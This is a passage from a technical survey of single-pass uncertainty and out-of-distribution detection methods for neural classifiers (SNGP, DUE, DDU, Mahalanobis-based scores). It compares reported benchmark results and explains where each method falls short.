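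Both SNGP papers report results for a 28-layer Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, averaged over ten runs. The 2020 figures are areas under the precision-recall curve and the 2022 figures are AUROCs, so figures from different years can't be meaningfully compared. The ensembles have ten members.

| ID and OOD data | 2020: softmax | 2020: SNGP | 2020: ensemble | 2022: softmax | 2022: SNGP | 2022: ensemble |
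|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.781 | 0.990 | 0.964 | 0.946 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.835 | 0.905 | 0.888 | 0.893 | 0.902 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.882 | 0.923 | 0.888 | 0.799 | 0.846 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.745 | 0.801 | 0.780 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.814 |

SNGP beats the ensemble on all four pairs in the 2020 results, but only on SVHN in the 2022 results, where it is barely better than softmax on the near-OOD pairs. The largest gain in the table, from 0.781 to 0.990, is probably largely due to an unusually poor baseline, since averaging ten dropout runs of the same architecture scored 0.971.

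The choice of score also affects how well SNGP detects out-of-distribution inputs. Liu and colleagues report that SNGP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN is 0.984 with the Dempster–Shafer score and 0.960 with the largest softmax probability. Changing the score improved the result more than switching from a softmax network to SNGP did.

SNGP's calibration results are stronger. In the 2022 experiments, its calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 0.017, compared with 0.028 for the softmax network and 0.011 for the ensemble. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.030, compared with 0.107 for the softmax network and 0.041 for the ensemble. SNGP's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the softmax network's on both datasets.

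### SNGP's results on chatbot requests

The CLINC dataset tests whether a chatbot can recognize requests that it cannot serve. It has 150 in-scope services with 150 training sentences each, and 1,500 out-of-scope sentences. Both papers report the same experiment with BERT as the feature extractor:

| Method | Accuracy on in-scope requests | Calibration error | AUROC for out-of-scope requests |
|---|---|---|---|
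| Softmax | 96.5% | 0.024 | 0.897 |
| SNGP | 96.6% | 0.014 | 0.969 |
| Ensemble of ten | 97.5% | 0.013 | 0.964 |
| Ensemble of ten SNGP models | 97.4% | 0.009 | 0.973 |

Softmax gives an out-of-scope sentence lower uncertainty than an in-scope one in about 10 of 100 pairs, compared with about 3 for SNGP. This improvement is much larger than on the near-OOD image pairs, and SNGP detects out-of-scope sentences as well as the ensemble does while using only one model. BERT had already learned general sentence features before training on this task, so the result may not carry over to networks trained from scratch.

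### DUE's results

Van Amersfoort and colleagues also included DUE and SNGP in the comparison of Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 against SVHN described earlier. Averaged over five runs, DUE had an AUROC of 0.958 and SNGP had 0.940, both between the single softmax network (0.932) and the ensemble of five (0.967). SV-DKL with DUE's constrained feature extractor scored 0.959 but took twice as long to train. DUE was slightly less accurate than the softmax network, at 95.6% against 96.2%.

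Van Amersfoort and colleagues take DUE's lead over SNGP as evidence that inducing points are the better approximation. Liu and colleagues' later SNGP result of 0.960, on the same pair of datasets with the same architecture, weakens this conclusion. DUE led by 0.018 in the first comparison, which is about as much as the two SNGP results differ. Both methods also have a calibration error of 0.018 on CIFAR-10, with SNGP's figure taken from the 2020 paper.

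DUE's other test is a regression task, predicting how much a treatment will help a particular person. The data covers about 750 cases from the Infant Health and Development Program. DUE predicts each person's outcome with and without treatment, and the difference is the estimated effect. The variance of that difference is high if the training data contains no similar people who received the treatment, or none who went without it. In such cases the system should defer to an expert.

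The table gives the error on the cases that remain after deferring either random cases or the most uncertain ones, averaged over 1,000 runs. The system deferred 10% of cases on the standard data and 50% on a harder version in which the test population differs from the training population.

| Method | Standard: random | Standard: most uncertain | Harder: random | Harder: most uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
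| DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.63 | 1.05 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 1.14 | 0.76 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| One network with dropout sampling | 1.10 | 0.76 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

DUE has the lowest error in every column. Part of its lead comes from better predictions, since it is also ahead when the deferred cases are random. On the standard data, choosing the deferred cases by uncertainty rather than at random cuts error by 47% for DUE, 33% for the ensemble and 31% for dropout. On the harder version, the cuts are 36% for DUE, 32% for the ensemble and 45% for dropout. Dropout therefore gains the most from its uncertainty on the data with more unfamiliar cases, where distance awareness should help most.

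### Adding label noise

SNGP's variance describes uncertainty about the class scores, but some errors come from noise in the labels. ImageNet has about a hundred breeds of dog, and its labellers often confused similar ones. Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021) add a model of this noise to SNGP in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* and call the result HetSNGP.

HetSNGP computes the class scores and their variance as SNGP does, then models label noise by adding random noise to the scores. The size and correlations of this noise depend on the input, so a photograph of a terrier can have correlated noise in the scores of several terrier breeds. A small extra output layer predicts the noise from the features, describing the correlations with a few shared patterns instead of a full matrix so that it stays manageable with thousands of classes. The Gaussian process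 variance should dominate for unfamiliar images, and the label noise should dominate for familiar but ambiguous ones.

The order of the two steps matters in training. In the other designs that Fortuin and colleagues tried, the noise layer tended to account for as much of the uncertainty as possible, including the part that should depend on distance.

On ImageNet, the label noise model raised accuracy from 75.7% for SNGP to 76.9% for HetSNGP, while a network with the noise model alone reached 77.1%. HetSNGP's calibration error was 0.033, the same as a softmax network's, compared with 0.014 for SNGP. When Fortuin and colleagues trained on the 21,843 classes of ImageNet-21k and tested on the standard ImageNet classes, HetSNGP was the most accurate at 80.6%, compared with 80.0% for softmax and 79.9% for SNGP.

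The experiments give no useful evidence about OOD detection. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, every method scored an AUROC of about 0.5 against CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. Against photographs of places, the scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.53. Fortuin and colleagues describe HetSNGP as on par with the best methods, but only because all of them performed near chance. Liu and colleagues got about 0.80 for both softmax and SNGP with CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, so the low scores probably reflect how Fortuin and colleagues measured uncertainty.

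### Cheaper and richer inference

Recent work has tried to improve the last step of these layers, which converts uncertain class scores into probabilities. The average softmax of normally distributed scores has no closed-form formula, so the 2020 version of SNGP estimated it from ten sampled sets of scores, and HetSNGP also uses sampling. In *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025) measured the computation needed to draw 1,000 samples at about 7% of a forward pass on a 50-layer residual network. The share is larger for the small models used on embedded devices.

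They remove the sampling by replacing the softmax. Each class score $s$ goes through a function with values between 0 and 1, such as the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi(s)$, and dividing by the sum over all classes turns the results into probabilities. If the score has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $\Phi(s)$ is exactly

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

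For a mean of 2 and a variance of 3, the value falls from 0.98 to 0.84. The only approximation is averaging the numerator and the sum separately, which is exact when the sum doesn't vary. The calculation uses one variance per class and no covariances, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of classes. The formula resembles SNGP's rescaling of class scores, but on artificial data it came closer to the true average than that rescaling did for the softmax.

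Avoiding samples did not make the predictions worse. Mucsányi and colleagues tested the formula on SNGP, the label noise model and an ordinary output layer with a Laplace approximation. On ImageNet, all three had lower calibration errors than their softmax versions and detected distorted images better. Detection was hard because the images had the lightest of five levels of distortion and still showed ImageNet classes. The Laplace layer had the best AUROC among the sampling-free combinations they tabulate, at 0.639. The gains over softmax don't come from the formula alone, because the networks also used a different training loss from the softmax versions, one that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

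In *Flow-Induced Diagonal Gaussian Processes*, Lin, Patane and colleagues (2025) address the inducing points instead. In their test, a standard variational Gaussian process on a small residual network gave largely overlapping scores to CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images. They attribute this to the normal distribution over the inducing values being too simple, and replace it with a normalizing flow, a learned invertible function that turns a normal distribution into a more complicated one. Their inducing variables summarize the network's weights, whereas DUE's summarize the training inputs. This reduces the number of stored parameters by about half but makes predictions slower.

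Their OOD score multiplies a layer's activations by the gradient of the loss, with the predicted class as the label, and measures how much of the result lies outside the space spanned by the inducing weights. Lin and colleagues call this single-pass detection, but computing the gradient requires a backward pass as well as the forward one.

Lin and colleagues also state a theorem under which every ID input scores lower than every OOD input. Its condition compares two quantities computed from the trained weights, and the typical values they report, 0.15 and 0.06, satisfy it. But the condition would still hold if the ID and OOD inputs were swapped, so perfect separation needs a further assumption about how they differ. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rigorously prove the bound, because the OOD distribution is unknown during training.

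## Fitting a density to the features after training: DDU

DDU adds its distance measure after training has finished, so the measure doesn't affect the network's predictions. DUQ, SNGP and DUE build theirs into training.

### The algorithm

Mukhoti and colleagues build the detector in four steps:

1. Train a softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization, using the usual cross-entropy loss.
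2. Run the training inputs through the network once and record their features.
3. For each class $c$ with $N_c$ of the $N$ training inputs, compute the mean $\mu_c$, the covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ and the class's share $\pi_c$ of the training data:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i \in c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma_c = \frac{1}{N_c - 1}\sum_{i \in c}(z_i - \mu_c)(z_i - \mu_c)^\top, \qquad \pi_c = \frac{N_c}{N}$$

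4. For a new input with features $z$, compute the softmax probabilities and the total density

$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^d\, |\Sigma_c|}}\, \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c)\right).$$

Here $d$ is the number of features. The covariance matrix describes how much each feature varies within the class and how the features vary together. Each class gets its own Gaussian density, whose exponent is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance to the class centroid. Statisticians call this model Gaussian discriminant analysis. Fitting it needs no gradient descent, because the labels already show which Gaussian each training input belongs to.

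A low density marks the input as OOD, and the softmax output should then be ignored. If the density is high, the softmax entropy shows whether the input is clear or ambiguous.

Mukhoti and colleagues also change the network in two small ways. When a standard residual network halves the resolution, its shortcut connection keeps only the top-left position of each two-by-two patch. They average all four positions instead, so that a change in any of them reaches the next layer. They also replace the ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

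### A two-class example

The earlier example had two features, with class A centred on (1, 0) and class B on (−1, 0). Suppose that A has a standard deviation of 0.2 along $h_1$ and 0.5 along $h_2$, that B has 0.2 in both directions, and that each class supplies half of the training data. The table gives the natural logarithm of the density:

| Features | Probability of the predicted class | Log density |
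|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), centre of A | 0.88 | −0.2 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | −2.2 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.88 | −11.8 |
| (0, 0), on the boundary | 0.50 | −11.5 |
| (10, 0) | 0.999999998 | −1,013 |
| (1, 50) | 0.88 | −5,000 |

The points (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are equally far from their nearest centroids and get the same softmax confidence. But (1, 1) is two standard deviations from the centre of A and (−1, 1) is five from the centre of B, so the density at (−1, 1) is about 14,000 times lower. The density is also very low at (10, 0), where the softmax confidence is almost 1.

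The boundary point (0, 0) also has a low density, because none of the training data lies there. Ambiguous training examples would raise it by widening both classes. If the standard deviation along $h_1$ were 0.5 for both, the log density at (0, 0) would rise to −1.9, while at (10, 0) it would still be −163. The boundary point would then count as familiar but ambiguous.

The density also depends on how compact a class is. The density at the centre of B is 2.5 times that at the centre of A, and the effect grows with the number of features. With 640 features, a class that spreads 10% more than another in every direction has a log density 61 lower at its centre. For Gaussian features, the log densities of inputs from one class have a standard deviation of only about 18. A single threshold for all classes can therefore flag far more ordinary members of a widely spread class than of a compact one.

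### Why ambiguity and unfamiliarity need separate scores

An ensemble can separate the two kinds of uncertainty by comparing its members' predictions. The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the members' predictions, which reflects ambiguity, plus the mutual information, which measures how much the members disagree. Suppose there are two classes and two members. For a blurred digit, both members give each class 0.5. For an unfamiliar image, one member gives the first class 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01.

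| Input | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred digit | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar image | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

The entropy of the averaged prediction is the same for both images, but the mutual information is high only for the unfamiliar one. With a single network, we can compute only the entropy of its own prediction, which in this example is lower for the unfamiliar image.

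Mukhoti and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two inputs have the same entropy under the ensemble but the members disagree more about the first, at least one member has a lower softmax entropy for the first than for the second. This is because the members' average entropy equals the ensemble's entropy minus their disagreement. The result also helps explain why the entropy of the same OOD image varied so much between training runs.

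They demonstrate the problem with Dirty-MNIST, a dataset that is half ordinary MNIST and half ambiguous digits. To make each ambiguous digit, they encoded two MNIST images with a generative network, blended the codes, and decoded the result. They used an ensemble of digit classifiers to give each image several plausible labels, and used the ensemble's mutual information to help remove images that resembled no digit. Dirty-MNIST has 120,000 training and 20,000 test images.

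The researchers trained three networks on it and used FashionMNIST as the OOD data. Two of them, LeNet and VGG-16, are older designs without residual connections. The third is an 18-layer residual network with spectral normalization.

| Network | AUROC of softmax entropy | AUROC of density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| Residual network (DDU) | 0.830 | 0.999 |

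Softmax entropy does about equally badly on all three networks, because clothing and ambiguous digits get similar entropies. The density separates clothing from digits almost perfectly, but only in the residual network. It doesn't separate clear digits from ambiguous ones, so DDU still needs softmax entropy for that. The networks differ in much more than the distance constraint, so this test doesn't show what the constraint contributes.

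Mukhoti and colleagues also checked whether the density rises with more training data, as it should if it reflects epistemic uncertainty. When they trained on 10%, 20% and 100% of CIFAR-10, the average log density of the test images rose from −1,715 to −1,290 and then −325, while the softmax entropy stayed between 0.23 and 0.32. They report a correlation of 0.96 between the negative log density and an ensemble's mutual information, but it is based on only three pairs of averages, one for each training set size, so it is weak evidence that the two measures agree on individual images.

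### Why the fitted Gaussians don't also classify

The Gaussians could also predict the class, by comparing how much each contributes to the density at $z$. This would make the softmax layer unnecessary. Mukhoti and colleagues argue against it because fitting a classifier and fitting a density are different objectives. For an input with label $y$, the log probability splits into two parts:

$$\log q(y, z) = \log q(y \mid z) + \log q(z)$$

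Training a softmax layer maximizes the first part, the best density estimate maximizes the second, and Gaussian discriminant analysis maximizes their sum. At that maximum, any small change to the Gaussians that improves one part makes the other worse, unless the same Gaussians maximize both. That can happen when the classes form well-separated clusters, but it rarely does when some inputs are ambiguous.

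They tested this on artificial points in a plane, with three classes and 4% wrong labels. Lower losses are better:

| Model fitted to maximize | Loss on the labels | Loss on the density |
|---|---|---|
| The label probability | 0.179 | 5.300 |
| The sum (Gaussian discriminant analysis) | 0.217 | 4.758 |
| The density, ignoring labels | – | 4.707 |

The Gaussians of two classes must overlap to represent uncertainty about a label, but this makes them too wide to describe the points well. Gaussians that fit the points closely overlap less, so they classify ambiguous points too confidently.

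On CIFAR-10, the fitted Gaussians were almost as accurate as the softmax layer of the same network, classifying 95.9% of the test images correctly compared with 96.0%, but they were less well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.041 compared with 0.022.

The argument applies to models with one Gaussian per class and does not rule out using a single model for both tasks. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that a density with a small Gaussian around every training point can be optimal for both objectives on the training data. Such a model would have to store the features of every training input, and it could still do poorly on new inputs even if it fit the training data perfectly.

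### Results on images

The main comparison uses a 28-layer Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with results averaged over 25 runs. All columns except accuracy give the AUROC for an OOD dataset:

| Method | Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 96.0% | 0.9444 | 0.8939 | 0.8842 |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 0.9371 | 0.8592 | 0.8683 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.9400 | 0.9113 | 0.8997 |
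| DDU | 96.0% | 0.9786 | 0.9134 | 0.9107 |
| Ensemble of five | 96.6% | 0.9773 | 0.9213 | 0.9006 |

DDU is the best single-pass method on all three OOD datasets. Its lead over the ensemble on SVHN is smaller than the margin of error of either figure. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble is clearly ahead, and DDU's lead over SNGP is only 0.002. With three other architectures, DDU is also ahead of the other single-pass methods and within about 0.005 of the ensemble on SVHN and CIFAR-100.

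DDU's large lead over SNGP on SVHN depends partly on which score is used for SNGP. Mukhoti and colleagues used the entropy of SNGP's averaged predictions, but Liu and colleagues used the Dempster–Shafer score and got 0.984, which is higher than DDU's result.

With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, DDU scored 0.875 against SVHN, compared with 0.795 for the ensemble and 0.774 for a single softmax network. Against Tiny ImageNet, DDU scored 0.831 and the ensemble 0.830.

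For ImageNet, the OOD data was ImageNet-O, a collection of images from other classes that its makers chose because an ordinary classifier was confident about them. With a 50-layer residual network, softmax entropy had an AUROC of 0.507, about the same as guessing. DDU scored 0.594, and mutual information from an ensemble of three networks scored 0.555. A wider network raised DDU's AUROC to 0.632, which is still too low for a reliable detector.

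Hofman and colleagues retested DDU in 2026 with their own implementation. They used an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet:

| ID and OOD data | One ordinary network | DDU | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 0.872 | 0.899 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 0.912 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 0.777 | 0.681 | 0.783 |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 0.779 | 0.798 | 0.820 |

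On CIFAR-10, DDU performed about as well as an ensemble. On ImageNet, it was slightly better than an ordinary network for far-OOD images but much worse for near-OOD images.

### Choosing which images to label

Mukhoti and colleagues also tested DDU in active learning. They started with 20 labelled MNIST digits and repeatedly added the five most uncertain images, retraining the network each time. Reaching 90% accuracy took 245 labelled images with softmax entropy and 160 with DDU. With an ensemble of three networks, it took 185 using total entropy and 155 using mutual information.

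The difference was larger in the pool of mostly ambiguous digits described earlier. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images, while softmax entropy never exceeded about 50%. The ensemble did worse with total entropy than with mutual information, because ambiguous digits raise total entropy too.

Such a pool favours a method that avoids ambiguity. Hofman and colleagues found less benefit on ordinary data. On CIFAR-10, the average accuracy over all rounds of labelling was 81.4% for DDU's density, 79.4% for random choices and 81.9% for the softmax entropy of the same kind of network. On an artificial dataset of numerical tables, the average was 69.3% for density and 87.5% for random choices.

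### Too few examples for the number of features

The density requires the inverse of each class's covariance matrix, which may not exist. The features of the $N_c$ training inputs in class $c$ vary around their mean in at most $N_c - 1$ independent directions. If $N_c$ is no larger than the number of features, at least one direction has zero variance, and the formula divides by zero.

| Training data | Examples per class | Features |
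|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 5,000 | 640 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 500 | 640 |
| ImageNet, 50-layer residual network | about 1,280 | 2,048 |
| 300 MNIST digits, 18-layer residual network | about 30 | 512 |

Only the first row has enough examples. The usual remedy is to add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to every variance. Fortuna, a library that adapts the DDU researchers' code, first tries zero and an extremely small number, then values from $10^{-10}$ to 0.1, and keeps the first that gives valid densities at the class means. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gmm* has a default regularization setting of $10^{-6}$.

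The choice of $\varepsilon$ can have a large effect. If an input differs from the class mean by 0.1 in a direction where the training features don't vary, its log density falls by $0.1^2/(2\varepsilon)$, which is 50 million for $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$, 5,000 for $10^{-6}$ and 0.05 for 0.1. With a very small $\varepsilon$, the density mostly measures how far an input lies outside the directions in which the class's training examples vary, and differences within those directions have little effect.

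This probably explains some extreme values in Mukhoti and colleagues' test with growing amounts of data. The average log density of the test images was −270 trillion with 1% of Dirty-MNIST (about 120 images per class), −79 trillion with 2% (about 240) and −1,279 with 10% (about 1,200). The network has 512 features, so only the largest subset had more images per class than features. But a tenth of CIFAR-10, with 500 images per class, was also slightly too small and gave no such extreme value, so the size of the constant probably also matters.

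DDU sometimes works well despite having too few examples per class. It matched or beat the ensemble on CIFAR-100, and it chose MNIST digits well with at most a few dozen labelled examples per class. OOD inputs can still stand out if, in the directions without variance, they differ from the training data more than new ID inputs do. But the shortage is a plausible reason for the weak near-OOD result on ImageNet and for the failure on the artificial tables, where Hofman and colleagues had at most about 320 labelled examples per class and a network layer with 1,024 units.

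A single covariance matrix for all classes would be estimated from many more examples. It would also save memory, since a thousand matrices of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers take about 17 gigabytes in 32-bit format. But in the 2023 version of their paper, Mukhoti and colleagues report that OOD detection works better with separate matrices than with a shared one.

### Features that are not Gaussian

A Gaussian is symmetric around a single peak, but the features of a class may form several clusters. Suppose half of a class's training images have a value near −3 for some feature and the other half near 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each half. The fitted Gaussian peaks at 0, where there are no training images, and its density there is 1.6 times as high as at the centre of either cluster. An OOD image in the gap would therefore get a higher density than most of the training images.

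Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that more complex models, such as normalizing flows, might describe the features better, but argue that Gaussians are simple to fit and good enough to beat more complicated methods. Detection only requires that OOD inputs get lower densities than ID inputs, so a poor fit does no harm if it preserves that order. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that it usually does for networks trained on that dataset, but they don't show that the features are Gaussian.

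### One Gaussian per class for every pixel

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* applies DDU to networks that classify every pixel in an image. These networks compute a feature vector at each position, and the paper fits one Gaussian per class and uses it at all positions. Fitting a separate Gaussian for each class at each position would require 250,000 Gaussians per class for a 500 by 500 image.

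To check that this is reasonable, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* compares each class's average features at pairs of distant pixels, such as one near the top of the image and one near the bottom. The averages for the same class at two positions were much closer than the averages for different classes. This is plausible because the network's last layer applies the same weights at every position, so a class must have similar features everywhere to get a high score.

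The experiment used photographs from Pascal VOC 2012, a collection of images with a label for every pixel. The researchers compared DDU with softmax entropy, MC dropout and an ensemble of three networks. All four segmented the images about equally well. The researchers then marked each prediction as certain or uncertain at a range of thresholds, and measured how often certain predictions were right and how often wrong predictions had been marked uncertain. DDU did best on both measures at most thresholds.

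The test used ordinary validation images, so it measures how well the uncertainty matches errors rather than how well it detects unfamiliar objects. DDU's two scores differed in the example images. Softmax entropy was high along the edges of objects, where it is unclear which object a pixel belongs to. In one photograph, the network assigned the wrong class to a large patch. The density was low across the whole patch, while the entropy was high only around its edges.

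## Centroid distances on ordinary and pretrained networks

Researchers can also compute a distance score on a classifier trained without any distance constraint. This requires no retraining, only the network's features and one run over the training data. On such networks, distance scores usually detect far-OOD inputs better than softmax confidence does, but often have no advantage on near-OOD inputs.

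### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, start from a trained softmax classifier. They compute the centroid $\mu_c$ of each class's training features and a single covariance matrix that all classes share:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i \in c} (z_i - \mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

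The score of an input with features $z$ is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$M(z) = \min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

DDU, by contrast, fits a separate covariance matrix to each class.

Suppose there is one class with its centroid at (0, 0), a variance of 4 along the first feature and 0.25 along the second:

| Features | Straight-line distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis distance |
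|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 9/4 = 2.25 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 2.25/0.25 = 9 | 3 |

The first point is twice as far from the centroid in a straight line, but only 1.5 standard deviations away. The second is three standard deviations away, so it is more unusual.

Lee and colleagues justify the shared matrix by a link to the softmax. Apart from a constant, the log density of a Gaussian class is

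$$-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c.$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the class probabilities. The rest is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is what a softmax layer computes. The cancelled term grows with the square of the distance from the data, so the Mahalanobis score restores information that the softmax drops. This match doesn't prove that a softmax network's features are Gaussian, since other distributions lead to the same class probabilities. But assigning images to the nearest centroid by this distance was about as accurate as using the softmax layer.

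### What the 2018 version needed

Lee and colleagues trained a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN as the OOD data. The distance alone did not beat ODIN, the best existing detector, which computes a softmax score using a modified input and flattened probabilities.

| Score | AUROC | House numbers detected when 95% of CIFAR-10 images pass |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.899 | 32% |
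| ODIN | 0.967 | 87% |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 0.939 | 55% |
| With a modified input | 0.983 | 92% |
| With several layers | 0.984 | 91% |
| With both | 0.991 | 96% |

The method modifies the input by changing every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that brings the features closer to the nearest centroid, then measures the distance again. This helps if the distance shrinks more for ID images than for OOD images. The other addition is to measure the distance in several layers and combine the results in a weighted sum.

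Modifying the input requires a gradient and another run of the network, so this version is no longer a single-pass method. A bigger problem is that Lee and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ and the layer weights using 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset they tested on. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) cites evidence that such tuning biases a detector towards the OOD examples used, and therefore omits the layer weights.

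Lee and colleagues also tuned the method without OOD data, using images altered to fool the classifier. The AUROC fell only to 0.955 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but from 0.984 to 0.844 for CIFAR-100 against SVHN. They state that their method tuned this way still outperforms ODIN tuned on OOD images, but ODIN scored higher on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, at 0.939.

Later work mostly uses the last layer's features without the extra steps. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) applies the same formula to sentences.

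### Subtracting what the classes have in common

The plain distance often fails on near-OOD inputs. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) traced this to directions in feature space that don't help distinguish the classes. The squared distance is a sum with one term per direction. In a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the terms for the 120 directions with the most variance were clearly larger for CIFAR-10 images than for CIFAR-100 images, while the other directions added about the same amount for both.

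Suppose a network has 640 features, each with a variance of 1 within a class. An OOD image is 5 standard deviations from the nearest centroid in one direction and looks like an ID image in the other 639. Its squared distance averages 639 + 25 = 664, compared with 640 for ID images. But squared distances in both groups have a standard deviation of about 36, so the AUROC is only about 0.68.

The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts a second distance, $M_0(z)$, which uses the mean and covariance of the whole training set without regard to class:

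$$M_{\text{rel}}(z) = M(z) - M_0(z)$$

If the classes differ only in the first direction, the subtraction cancels the terms for the other 639 directions, which are the same in both distances. In the first direction, the variance of the whole training set is much larger than the variance within a class, so the subtraction removes little and the OOD image stands out. In a similar case simulated by Ren and colleagues, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 1.

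The subtraction also removes evidence that an input is unfamiliar. An input 100 standard deviations away in one of the 639 shared directions has a squared distance of about 10,000 by both measures, so its relative score is close to that of an ordinary ID input. The score measures distance only in directions where the classes differ, which suits near-OOD inputs better than far-OOD ones.

Ren and colleagues tested the relative score on networks trained from scratch and on pretrained ones. In each pair, the first dataset is ID, and all figures are AUROCs:

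| Network and data | Mahalanobis | Relative | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| Convolutional network, bacterial DNA | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |
| Fine-tuned vision transformer, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.923 |
| BERT without fine-tuning, chatbot requests | 0.755 | 0.920 | – |
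| Fine-tuned BERT, chatbot requests | 0.979 | 0.976 | 0.970 |

The relative score helps most when BERT has had no training on the chatbot task, probably because many of its features are unrelated to the type of request. Fine-tuning removes most of the advantage, and Ren and colleagues suggest this is because most of the remaining features help to separate ID from OOD inputs. On DNA, however, the relative score still did better with a fine-tuned BERT-style model (0.720 versus 0.559).

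In the last row, softmax confidence did about as well as SNGP did in Liu and colleagues' chatbot test, where the softmax baseline was far behind. This also weakens the case for a special output layer on text, because the details of fine-tuning may matter as much.

### Distance to the nearest training examples

Both Mahalanobis scores rely on each class forming a single cluster. An alternative that doesn't is nearest-neighbour distance, the distance from an input's features to those of the $k$-th closest training example, usually after scaling all feature vectors to length 1. In the earlier example of a class with two clusters, near −3 and 3, the unscaled nearest-neighbour distance midway between them is about 3, much larger than for a typical image of the class.

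The drawback is that the detector has to store the training features and search them for every input. With a network that produces 2,048 features per image, the ImageNet training features take up about 10.5 gigabytes in 32-bit format. A thousand centroids and one shared covariance matrix need about 25 megabytes.

### Feature length

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, investigated why Mahalanobis distance works well on some ImageNet networks and badly on others that classify equally well. They measured the share of OOD images that a detector misses when its threshold accepts 95% of ID images. On NINCO, an OOD dataset from which images of ImageNet classes were removed, the Mahalanobis detector missed 31.3% with one vision transformer and 58.2% with SwinV2, a more accurate transformer.

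They attribute the difference to the length of the feature vectors. Under a Gaussian with many dimensions, this length hardly varies. For 1,024 features with mean 0 and variance 1, the average length is about 32 and its standard deviation only about 0.7. SwinV2's feature vectors also have 1,024 dimensions, but their lengths vary far more than its fitted Gaussians predict, both between classes and within them. In the first vision transformer, the lengths roughly match the Gaussian model's predictions.

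An example shows how this can distort the score. The features of class A always point along $h_1$ and those of class B along $h_2$. In both classes, feature length has mean 4 and variance 8. Each class varies in only one direction, so the shared covariance matrix averages 8 and 0, giving a variance of 4 along both $h_1$ and $h_2$.

| Input | Features | Mahalanobis distance | Straight-line distance after scaling to length 1 |
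|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, long | (8, 0) | 2.0 | 0 |
| OOD, short | (0.7, 0.7) | 1.7 | 0.77 |
| OOD, long | (7, 7) | 3.8 | 0.77 |

Both OOD inputs point in a direction that neither class uses. Before scaling, the short one has a lower distance than a member of class A. After scaling, only direction matters, so both are equally far from the nearest centroid.

The remedy, called Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the centroids and the covariance matrix, and does the same to the feature vector of each new input. In SwinV2, the variances of the individual classes matched the shared covariance matrix better after this change.

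Müller and Hein also changed the feature lengths directly. Lengthening the OOD features improved detection with the unscaled distance, and shortening them worsened it. This explains why the unscaled distance can miss black or other single-colour images, which often produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors. With SwinV2, the unscaled distance missed at least 10% of the images in 10 of 17 tests on such simple artificial inputs, while the scaled distance did so in none.

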